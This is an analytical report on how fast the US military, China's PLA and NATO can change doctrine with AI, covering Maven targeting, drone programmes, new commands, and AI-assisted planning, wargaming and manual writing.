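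This pace is less unusual than it sounds. In the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, from March 19 to April 18, air forces used about 29,000 munitions, or roughly 970 a day, without this kind of AI. There were fewer targets than munitions because many targets took more than one bomb, but the two campaigns were probably of similar intensity.

The more striking change is that targeting takes far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets. CSIS quotes an assessment that the corps needed roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than two thousand. This comparison probably overstates the reduction, because the entire headquarters that ran the 2003 air campaign had 1,966 people at its peak, and many of them did other work. The corps was also not at war. But even a tenfold reduction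 would let a commander run a large air campaign with a much smaller staff, or keep the staff and examine each target more closely.

### Why faster targeting need not mean new doctrine

In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners wanted to hit many kinds of strategic target from the first night. In 2026 the United States and Israel used the same approach against Iran on a larger scale, and AI helped staffs carry it out faster. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours.

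A doctrine also has to connect the strikes to winning the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months later Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory." The software was never meant to judge whether more strikes would make Iran give in. American leaders had to make that judgment, and they might have failed in the same way with slower targeting.

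Supply has not caught up with the faster targeting either. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but bad at linking them to logistics and procurement. He asked whether its supply chains could support 13,000 strikes every 38 days for months or years. Commanders can't plan on that pace unless they have enough munitions to sustain it.

Much of the force was also barely affected. Maven serves headquarters, so an infantry platoon or a destroyer's crew can fight much as before. Steckler gives an example from 2024, when US warships were fighting the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. One captain delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The decision was reasonable because there was no doctrine or training to go by.

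Doctrine may have to change first in how targets are reviewed. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson argues that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab, housed in a former military complex, killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The New York Times reported that American investigators had found the United States responsible. The strike makes it harder to put off deciding how much checking each target needs, though none of this shows that Maven caused the mistake.

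The military needs reliable AI suppliers, because officers can hardly write doctrine around a tool that a contract dispute may remove during a war. Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it powered functions in Maven. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, which would have removed the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another.

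### Replicator and LUCAS

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small munitions that circle until an operator picks a target. Switchblades had performed poorly in Ukraine against Russian jamming, and they cost roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

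Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main reason. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, had given Replicator no budget of its own because she wanted to avoid "new bureaucracy." The money came through the services, so the team had to use the services' existing types of contract. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so. One office then managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition.

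Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing, so better management alone might not have produced thousands of drones. Still, Replicator was organized in almost the opposite way to Polaris, the missile program whose chief had his own office and first claim on the Navy's money and staff. Hicks avoided creating a new bureaucracy for Replicator, so its team had to work through several existing ones.

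The Pentagon has since replaced its scattered program offices with executives who each control a group of related weapons. Hegseth went further in July 2026 and created a single manager for drones. In his memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, he concedes that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale."

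The Pentagon can buy a drone quickly, as it did with the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. By comparison, the Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It flew a year later but was not ready for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024.

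LUCAS had a large head start because its designers copied Iran's Shahed, a drone already proven in Ukraine and the Middle East. It was also cheap and expendable, so little would have been lost if it failed, and it did not require pilots or tank crews to change their jobs. It is therefore better evidence of how fast the military can buy weapons than of how fast it can change doctrine or adopt AI. It is still unclear how many of the drones SpektreWorks can build.

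Foreign firms may fill some of the gap. A Ukrainian maker of fiber-optic drones and its British partner came first in the initial phase of Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition for more than $1 billion in contracts. They scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

### The "AI-first" strategy

Hegseth set out the "AI-first" strategy in a January 9, 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memo creates seven projects, only three of which directly concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. The other four projects cover intelligence and office work. One of them, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to all three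 million personnel.

Hegseth gave each project six months to produce a first demonstration, and gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name an official to oversee AI. New commercial models are supposed to reach the force within 30 days of their public release. This should keep the software current, but a service can't rewrite its tactics every month, so its doctrine would have to describe tasks, such as checking a target, in terms that still apply when the model changes.

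The memo directs the services to develop AI together with "warfighting concepts," and the Joint Staff to report on their progress every quarter. It never uses the word "doctrine." The Army distinguishes concepts, which are proposals about future war, from doctrine, so the strategy starts work that might later lead to doctrine.

Its most useful order may be the one on exercises. Hegseth wrote that budget officials would review any exercise or experiment that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. Units that fear losing money could start rehearsing with AI well before a manual requires it. They could also add a chatbot to an old exercise and change nothing else, much as the Army complied only formally with Kennedy's demands for counterinsurgency.

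### Drone doctrine and training

The Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to field unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. It also ordered defenses against drones for platoons by 2026 and for companies by 2027. These orders are for equipment, so a division could comply by accepting some drones that soldiers fly by remote control, without using AI or changing how it plans to fight.

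Written guidance is thinnest for drones that would choose their own targets. Steckler found in August 2026 that the United States had no rules of engagement for such weapons. Nobody had settled, for example, whether an autonomous weapon can act in self-defense, which matters because soldiers under attack may fire back without the usual approvals. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but lets officials decide what is appropriate. Replicator also gave units no new guidance on using the drones it delivered. The Army's guide *How the Army Fights* came out in October 2026, too late to change most units' training by December.

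The Army has had trouble before with a drone that worked less well in the field than planned. From 2014, it put Shadow drones under the same command as Apache attack helicopters so that the drones could find and mark targets for the pilots. But the Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. The pilots were also too busy to manage it. The Army kept the program until 2025, although Steckler, who served in one of the combined squadrons, reports that units had begun leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed.

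The US military is expanding its training on small drones, but the courses are short. An Army course that began in 2025 lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps has six courses that last two to fifteen days. All are far shorter than the roughly three months a new pilot needs in Ukraine. Drones with more autonomy would require less flying skill, but soldiers would still have to learn when to trust them.

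### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the services' drone efforts together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities." Normally a service recruits, trains and equips forces, and a combatant command directs them in operations. The new command would do some of both, so that the people who fight with drones would also have a say in buying and changing them. Special Operations Command already works partly this way.

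Until the command exists, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also said that each military department would create job specialties for autonomous warfare. These specialties are the closest thing in the plan to the promotion path that Rosen considers essential. But the services would still have to create the jobs between a new recruit's specialty and the single four-star post before people could make a career in the field.

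The plan for a command for unmanned and autonomous systems has already changed at least once. In the spring, the Pentagon intended to create a sub-unified command, a headquarters under a combatant command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create a full combatant command instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

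Other headquarters have already begun creating their own autonomy commands. In April, U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced one for operations in Latin America. Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the Army created its own within two days of Hegseth's speech. These commands could become useful parts of the new structure, or rivals that it has to absorb.

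Project Agincourt's leaders set their first deadlines in a memo of November 30. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's authorities |
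| January 7, 2027 | Send the choice of commander to the president |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can first perform its basic mission |

The Pentagon needs a law to create a new combatant command. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. Hegseth could probably set up a working headquarters that way, but a successor could revoke the delegated authorities just as easily.

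Money is a bigger problem. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, had $225.9 million, and the administration requested more than $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much (MeriTalk, *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command*). Nearly all of the new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, according to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts (*The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). The start-up money for Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to come from such a bill too (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, 2026).

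Two leading Republican senators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted in June that the $350 billion reconciliation bill would pass (Insinna, *'Not an option': Top Senate defense appropriator says third reconciliation bill unlikely*, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the bill was "not going to happen" in its current form (Newsroom America, *Breaking Defense reports HASC chair doubts $350B reconciliation bill*, 2026). The Republicans' defeats in that month's midterm elections make it even less likely that they can pass it without Democratic votes.

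The command would probably still get some funding, because senators writing the regular defense budget have also made drones a priority. But a regular budget is unlikely to supply anything near $54 billion for one group, because the services have other uses for every extra dollar.

The October 2027 date is plausible for a headquarters with a commander, a staff and some units. Ukraine took only seven months to go from Zelensky's announcement of a drone branch to the law that made it permanent. But Ukrainian brigades had been fighting with drones for two years by then, and Ukraine built the branch around what they had learned. The American command would have to set up its headquarters first and then find out which ways of fighting work.

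## How fast are China and NATO changing?

China's leaders can reorganize their armed forces within months, but their officers have usually needed another five to eight years to write the doctrine for a new strategy. NATO can agree on principles and buy software for its own headquarters fairly quickly, but it can't make 32 national armed forces use either.

### When China changes its strategy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, serves the Communist Party rather than the state. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) counts nine national military strategies since 1949. He calls three of them major changes because they required the PLA to revise its doctrine, forces and training together.

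In his account, two things have to happen first: a war involving a great power or its clients shows that fighting has changed, and the party's top leaders agree on basic policy and on who is in charge. United leaders leave military affairs to senior officers, but when the leaders are divided, those officers get drawn into the quarrel because they are party members themselves, and the change in strategy is delayed.

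| New strategy | Main war behind it | From end of war to decision | New training program | New operations regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Korea, 1950–53 | About 3 years | Draft in 1958 | First two in 1961 |
| 1980 | Arab-Israeli War, 1973 | About 7 years | 1980 | 1988 |
| 1993 | Gulf War, 1991 | About 2 years | 1995 | 1999 |

The 1980 change shows how much of the delay can be political. Soviet divisions had threatened China's northern border since 1969, but China still officially planned to let an invader in and wear him down. From 1973 General Su Yu warned the leadership that this would not work against modern armor. Chinese infantry were trained to disable a tank by pushing grenades through its sight openings. But the Cultural Revolution had split the party, and nobody could act on the warning until Deng Xiaoping won the struggle to succeed Mao Zedong. A new chief of staff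 took over in March 1980, and the PLA had a new strategy that autumn.

In 1993 the gap was even shorter. The PLA began studying the Gulf War within days of its end, but party leaders were still divided over the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. They settled their differences at a congress in October 1992, and the new strategy followed in January.

Putting the strategies into practice took much longer. Officers took five, eight and six years to issue the main operations regulations, about as long as the US Army took with AirLand Battle. The reorganization that followed the 1993 strategy included a second round of troop cuts in 2003.

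Three cases is a small sample, and Fravel concedes that party unity is hard to measure. His dates mark when leaders decided to change strategy, so they are weak evidence of whether the change worked. In another of his cases, Mao single-handedly abandoned the 1956 strategy almost overnight, in a June 1964 speech to party officials. Fravel argues that Mao did this mainly to attack rivals over economic policy, yet the PLA was stuck with the new strategy for 16 years.

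### From "informatized" to "intelligentized" war

In 2004, after the wars in Kosovo and Iraq, the PLA adopted a strategy for "informationized" war, in which networks and data connect everything an armed force does. Chinese officials now speak of "intelligentized" war, which adds AI. In October 2020, they announced a 2027 goal of speeding up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. The PLA is therefore trying to add AI before it has finished two earlier modernizations.

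The PLA's doctrine fell far behind these slogans. Officers began drafting new regulations in 2004 but never issued them, so the 1999 regulations stayed in force until November 2020, when the PLA released a trial version of its Joint Operations Outline. According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), dozens of more specific texts were still to come. In 2021 Chinese military writers began describing a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. Under this concept, commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military system, then strike them with whichever forces were best placed.

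PLA leaders have complained that they can't update doctrine as they learn because it is issued in whole generations. Rules that took effect in March 2026 are supposed to fix this with yearly supplements and mid-term adjustments to plans for research on military theory. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reports that the army's own newspaper criticized researchers for exaggerating results and setting their own agendas. Tang estimates that once new doctrine exists, units would need several months to a year of training. That looks optimistic, since the training program for the 1993 strategy took almost three years just to appear.

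### A reorganization, then another

Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and its Central Military Commission, began the largest recent reorganization in late 2015. He replaced seven military regions with five theater commands, broke up the four departments that had run the PLA, and cut 300,000 troops. The theater commands were meant to get the services to fight together, but they went almost five years without doctrine written for them, until the 2020 outline.

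Xi also created the Strategic Support Force in December 2015 to combine space, cyber and electronic warfare. On April 19, 2024, he dissolved it and replaced it with three forces for space, cyberspace and information networks, all directly under the commission. C4ISRNET's *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (2024) reports that the change surprised observers, which suggests that such a decision requires little public argument in China.

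Analysts disagree about why the force lasted only eight years. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* suggests a mix of corruption, infighting and a search for efficiency, while its companion article, *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), argues that the force may have been designed to be temporary. Wuthnow's *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (2025) adds that Russia's failures in Ukraine were part of the motive. The eight years may have been well spent if the force was a transitional step, but if it was a mistake, Xi's power to reorganize quickly let him make it on a large scale and then correct it.

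### What the PLA is asking for

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for small sums and gave companies only three to six months to deliver, which suggests quick experiments. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to track ships, choose targets or predict political unrest.

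These requests show what the PLA wants, but not which systems worked or reached units. Many required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the kind of new company that supplies much of Ukraine's drone force.

China also has finished hardware. Its military parade in September 2025 featured ground and underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But showing this equipment in a parade is poor evidence that crews can fight with it.

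Evidence from exercises is more limited. The PLA tests its plans in computer simulations, and the Department of War is nearly certain that the PLA is adding AI to these simulations. The PLA also trains against "blue forces" that copy American equipment and tactics, and has tried to include lessons about drones from the war in Ukraine in its training. In its large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, it mainly practiced joint command and cooperation with the coast guard. As far as outsiders can tell, AI is better established in the PLA's planning than in its combat units.

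### Can a party-controlled army change faster?

The case that China can move fast is strongest for problems that money and factories can solve. Xi faces no opposition party that can cap his drone budget, as Taiwan's opposition capped its government's. China's announced defense budget has nearly doubled since his first full year in power. By January 2024 the country had more than 359 surveillance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018. Its factories also supply parts that drone makers in other countries struggle to replace. If changing doctrine only required building a million drones, China would probably finish first.

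China still needs officers to work out how to use AI-enabled defenses, and Xi has removed many of the officers who would do that. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its joint staff. That left only one general on the Central Military Commission besides Xi, and his career had been in discipline and personnel. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), Fravel counts 101 senior officers dismissed or missing since 2022, affecting about 52 percent of the PLA's 176 top posts. Replacements will be hard to find because officers usually spend three to five years in one grade before promotion, and the purge has also thinned the grade below.

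The effects may already be visible. In 2024 the PLA began each of its two big exercises around Taiwan within four days of the event that had angered Beijing. In 2025 the delay was 19 days in April and 12 in December. Bonny Lin, who compared the dates for CSIS, acknowledges that the delays may have been political. The December exercise was also large and well planned, although its commander had been promoted only a week earlier, so at least one headquarters recovered quickly.

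Joel Wuthnow, writing in the same collection, thinks the PLA could come out stronger because the next generals will be better educated and more comfortable with technology, and Xi may trust them more. The purge after Tiananmen is a precedent. It cut the commission from ten members to four and replaced six of the seven regional commanders, yet the major strategy of 1993 came within three months of a new commission taking office. However, staff officers had been preparing that strategy since 1991, and party leaders at the time let the generals do their work.

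It is less clear that Xi will. Articles in the army's newspaper imply that Zhang disagreed with Xi about how to build the force, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations*. If that is why Zhang was purged, his successors have good reason to report that everything is on schedule. A party can also look united because nobody dares to object. By Fravel's theory, the wars in Ukraine and Iran may have given China a reason for another major change, but the theory also depends on leaders who delegate.

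Distrust also extends to lower-ranking officers. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in AI that advises commanders because it doubts its officers' judgment. This distrust could speed up the adoption of planning and targeting software, which a headquarters can impose. But it is a bad starting point for drone tactics, because a PLA brigade commander would take a considerable risk by experimenting as freely as Ukrainian commanders do.

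The PLA also has no recent war of its own to learn from. Its last large campaign was the 1979 invasion of Vietnam. Inexperience doesn't have to delay a new strategy, because the PLA has always studied other countries' wars closely, and the three major changes in strategy that Fravel identifies all drew on this study. But inexperience does mean the PLA could adopt the wrong strategy and not find out for years.

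### How 32 countries change doctrine

NATO itself owns a little equipment, including a small fleet of surveillance drones, but its members supply nearly all the forces. Their representatives draft common doctrine and technical standards. Each government then decides whether to accept a standard, sometimes with reservations, and how to put it into national manuals and training. One reluctant member can delay a change in the alliance's overall strategy, as France did with flexible response in the 1960s.

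Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, studied how this system handles AI and other new technologies. They read the alliance's strategy documents and, in March 2023, interviewed at least eight senior officials in Brussels. They mainly found that NATO has become better at encouraging inventions than at getting them adopted. For example, allied defense ministers endorsed an AI strategy in October 2021, but NATO has neither the mandate nor the staff to check whether members follow it.

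The interviews also revealed a shortage of expertise. NATO's own science organization had no part in drafting the alliance's 2019 road map for new technologies, although nearly half of the organization's studies over the previous decade had dealt with subjects such as drones and hypersonic weapons. The road map ended up listing "data" and "space" as technologies. Roughly a quarter of NATO's personnel helped carry out the strategy that followed. Many of them learned the subject as they went, and the effort took specialists away from other work. One official saw a need for "translators" between engineers and politicians.

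These officials ran the programs they were describing, so their accounts are good evidence of problems at headquarters. They are weaker evidence of what happens in a Polish or Portuguese brigade, and they date from before drones dominated the fighting in Ukraine.

The road map itself came late. NATO's 2010 strategic concept, its main statement of purpose, mentioned emerging technologies once in passing. Its members did not approve a strategy for these technologies until February 2021, although NATO's own scientists had been working on several of them for most of that time. Members moved faster after that, agreeing four months later to create DIANA, a program that helps start-ups develop defense technology. But its budget was about €50 million, compared with more than $4 billion for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DIANA's money may pay for a promising prototype, but a government still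 has to buy the product and train soldiers to use it.

NATO was much quicker when it needed software for its own use. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven for the command that runs its operations, about six months after setting out its requirements. The product already existed, one headquarters would use it, and no member had to retrain its army first.

Herzog and Kunertova warn that the United States spends so much more on new technology than its European allies that American and European forces may find it harder to fight together. An American brigade that passes targets to its guns by software could have to wait for a neighboring European brigade that still does so by telephone. NATO can write a common standard for passing targets, as it already has for some aerial and ground robots, but both brigades need equipment that meets it.

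## Which steps could AI itself shorten?

American, Chinese and NATO officers all need years to turn a decision into manuals, software and trained units, and AI can now do part of that work. So far it has saved time mainly on drafting, coding and planning. It has shown little sign of shortening the steps that took longest in the past, such as building equipment, training units and promoting specialists to senior rank.

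A change in how a force fights takes roughly eight steps. Somebody notices a problem, and officers form a concept for dealing with it, then test it. Writers turn the concept into doctrine while engineers build the software and equipment and evaluators check them. Units then train, and people who have mastered the new way of fighting rise to command. Services often do several of these steps at once or repeat one.

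### Noticing a problem and planning a response

AI helps people notice a problem when the evidence is scattered across many reports. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes doctrine at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, gives the software 10, 20 or 30 documents and asks what they have in common, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. His office also gets weekly updates from specialists who follow the war in Ukraine, and AI can search those too. McMahan gives no figure for the time saved, but reading 30 reports closely could take a person several days.

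But armed services have rarely been slow for lack of reports. Better software might have shown American admirals sooner what aircraft carriers could do, but the admirals would still have had to believe the evidence.

The closest evidence on forming a concept comes from course-of-action planning, in which a staff works out different ways to carry out a mission with the forces it has. The US Air Force compared human staffs with AI tools in a 2025 series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two experiments, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third.

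| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools | Quality of the AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | No time given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than the humans made |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under one minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

The DASH-2 tools produced each plan about 400 times as fast as the humans did. But Major General Robert Claude said some plans had subtle errors, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Catching these errors takes expertise and time, so the useful speedup was well below 400 times.

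The 97 percent in DASH-3 needs similar care because it is the result for the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organizers announced closed airfields and delays manually. The test may therefore have left out some of what had caused problems for the tools in DASH-2. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

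Evidence from 2026 is thinner. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May experiment in which early results again suggested faster decisions. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a more recent two-week sprint but gives no speed figures, and the tools had not yet moved to the classified networks that crews would use in war. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the Army's experimental planner, COA-GPT, could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but that is a goal rather than a result. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, point out that secrecy makes such systems hard to judge and that few public evaluations cover the whole planning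 process.

Even if the best figures hold up, AI would save minutes or days for a staff that already knows how it wants to fight. A planner who gets ten ways to strike a list of targets is still planning an air campaign. Faster planning helps doctrine indirectly, because a staff that can plan in a minute can try an odd idea in an exercise and drop it if it fails.

### More war games, with the same blind spots

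A traditional war game takes months to prepare, partly because an analyst has to write down how each ship or aircraft should behave and code it into a simulation. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory gave that job to a language model connected to AFSIM, a simulation the US military already uses. The laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) reports that the team got a new scenario running in less than two weeks and thinks the full cycle could fall to a few days. The laboratory's *Generative Wargaming* now advertises games in days instead of months. Bob Chalmers, the project's technical lead, says that where a commander might ask the staff to game out three plans, an AI could game out thousands of variations.

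Using AI to play thousands of war games helps only if the games resemble the actual war. The officers at the Naval War College could have used AI to play the Pacific war ten thousand times and still given Japan the same aircraft as their own side in nearly every game.

The US Air Force plans to use AI for both sides in its wargames. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, says the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate." He hopes that AI personas of commanders and operators will help. Personas of Chinese commanders could be particularly valuable because China has fought no major war recently, but that will also make it hard to tell whether the personas are realistic.

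Language models also bring their own habits to a war game. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models playing out a US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Those models are now old, but *AI Arms and Influence* also compares newer models with those in an earlier experiment, which played a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. In that experiment, Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's was cooperative to a fault and Anthropic's was flexible. The newer models showed strikingly similar personalities in the paper's own simulated nuclear crises. The outcome of a war game could therefore depend partly on which company's model plays the enemy.

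### A field manual in eleven months

The clearest gain so far comes from the US Army's doctrine writers. Adam Wells writes doctrine at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, home of the Army's intelligence center. In KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster*, a local television report, he says a document usually takes 24 to 30 months. His team was about to publish the new Field Manual 2-0, *Intelligence*, after 11 months, a saving of 13 to 19 months, or 54 to 63 percent.

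Wells uses AI to try out ideas and write rough drafts. When the team has no specialist on a subject, it uploads other organizations' doctrine to an AI agent, questions the agent, and then looks for a real specialist to check the answers. AI also makes revisions easier, though Wells would like it to sort reviewers' comments better. People still check that the final text is complete and correct, and senior leaders still ask for changes. Wells thinks AI is "a long ways away" from producing complete doctrine.

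AI probably doesn't account for the whole saving. The writers had been using it for only about six months, so they seem to have begun the manual without it. The new FM 2-0 is also a revision. U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026) mentions expanded sections on enemy drones, and adding to a manual should take less time than starting one. Nobody wrote the same manual without AI for comparison. The estimate covers one document from one office, and it comes from someone who likes the tools.

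The gains sound much smaller at Fort Leavenworth, where the Army writes its broader manuals. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, February 2026) describes the changes there as small but adding up. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. McMahan gave another tool some early thoughts, got three paragraphs back and used one sentence, which he called powerful. He expects AI to speed up delivery, even if it is "just shaving at the margins."

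Both accounts may be accurate. Leavenworth was just starting to train its writers, and specialist centers such as Fort Huachuca are often short of people and time, so they have more work that AI could take on.

The Leavenworth writers also have to catch the software's mistakes. McMahan told Task & Purpose that the most common one is an invented source, such as a 1994 journal article attributed to a colonel who never wrote it. Richard Creed, who directs the office, insists that people review every line a language model writes. That rule limits how much time AI can save, because a careful review takes just as long however quickly the draft was written.

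Lack of experience, rather than writing time, may be what holds up new doctrine. Creed said in March 2026 that most of the past year's effort on drones had gone into fielding them and learning to use them, and that as units gain experience, "we can better determine what the doctrine should say." Writers who don't wait for that experience have to guess, as the Army did with the Pentomic division.

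### Quick code, slower approval

AI speeds up software more than any other part of the equipment. Lavelle (2025), in *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, describes a request from an aviator who flies the P-8, a Navy plane that hunts submarines. Planning flight schedules took up a couple of officers in a squadron every day. Buying software for it through the normal system would have cost millions and taken several years, so commanders assigned people to the job. With AI, an officer who can code can build such a tool without waiting for a contract. The companies in DASH-2 likewise had only two weeks to build their planning tools, although Claude said a version for real operations would take longer.

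Many military programmers could not yet work this way in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools* quotes a February document in which officials admitted that their developers lacked standard access to tools common in business.

New Pentagon rules that took effect in September encourage AI coding but treat its output as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). AI-written code must pass the same reviews as any other code, and a person must approve changes to anything critical for safety or security. These precautions are sensible, but if programmers write three times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, the code will wait in a queue. The U.S. Army's *Less talking more doing* also attributes lost speed to approval gates.

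In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the most advanced AI models will soon help with the project's security tests. This is the most promising use of AI in evaluation, because computers can run many software tests without waiting for a firing range or a brigade to become available.

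Other evaluation depends on people the Pentagon has not hired. GAO found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). And Ukraine sped up the approval of new drones mainly by changing its rules.

### Training and promotion

So far, AI has added to the training units need. In May 2026 the US Air Force was still finalizing a basic AI course for all its personnel and had not given a start date (Aviation A2Z, *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen*, 2026). Tucker writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. AI tutors and simulated opponents might eventually shorten courses, but published measurements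 of their effect are hard to find.

Trust, at least, can grow quickly. Many operators in DASH-3 began as skeptics and came to value the AI tools during the experiment. But they were working in a simulation, so a bad plan put no lives at risk.

AI offers the least help with promotion. According to Sampson, a reporter and former Army officer, the Army has created a career field for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* describes a proposed Air Force track that would let AI experts advance without moving into traditional management. Such a track should keep more of them in uniform, but it could also keep them out of the commands from which, in Rosen's account, officers change a service. A service that wants younger leaders can get them without AI by changing its promotion rules, as LeMay did for his best bomber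 crews.

### A worked example

A 400-fold gain in one step may hardly change the total time, because the other steps still take as long as before. If a reorientation takes T years and AI speeds up the steps that fill a share p of that time by a factor of s, the new time is T[(1−p) + p/s]. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose T is 20 years, p is 0.4 and s is 10. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real service. AI then shortens eight years of work to 0.8 and leaves the other twelve unchanged, for a total of 12.8 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, the change would still take 12 years.

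| Share of the 20 years that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 years | 16.4 years | 16 years |
| 40% | 16 years | 12.8 years | 12 years |
| 80% | 12 years | 5.6 years | 4 years |

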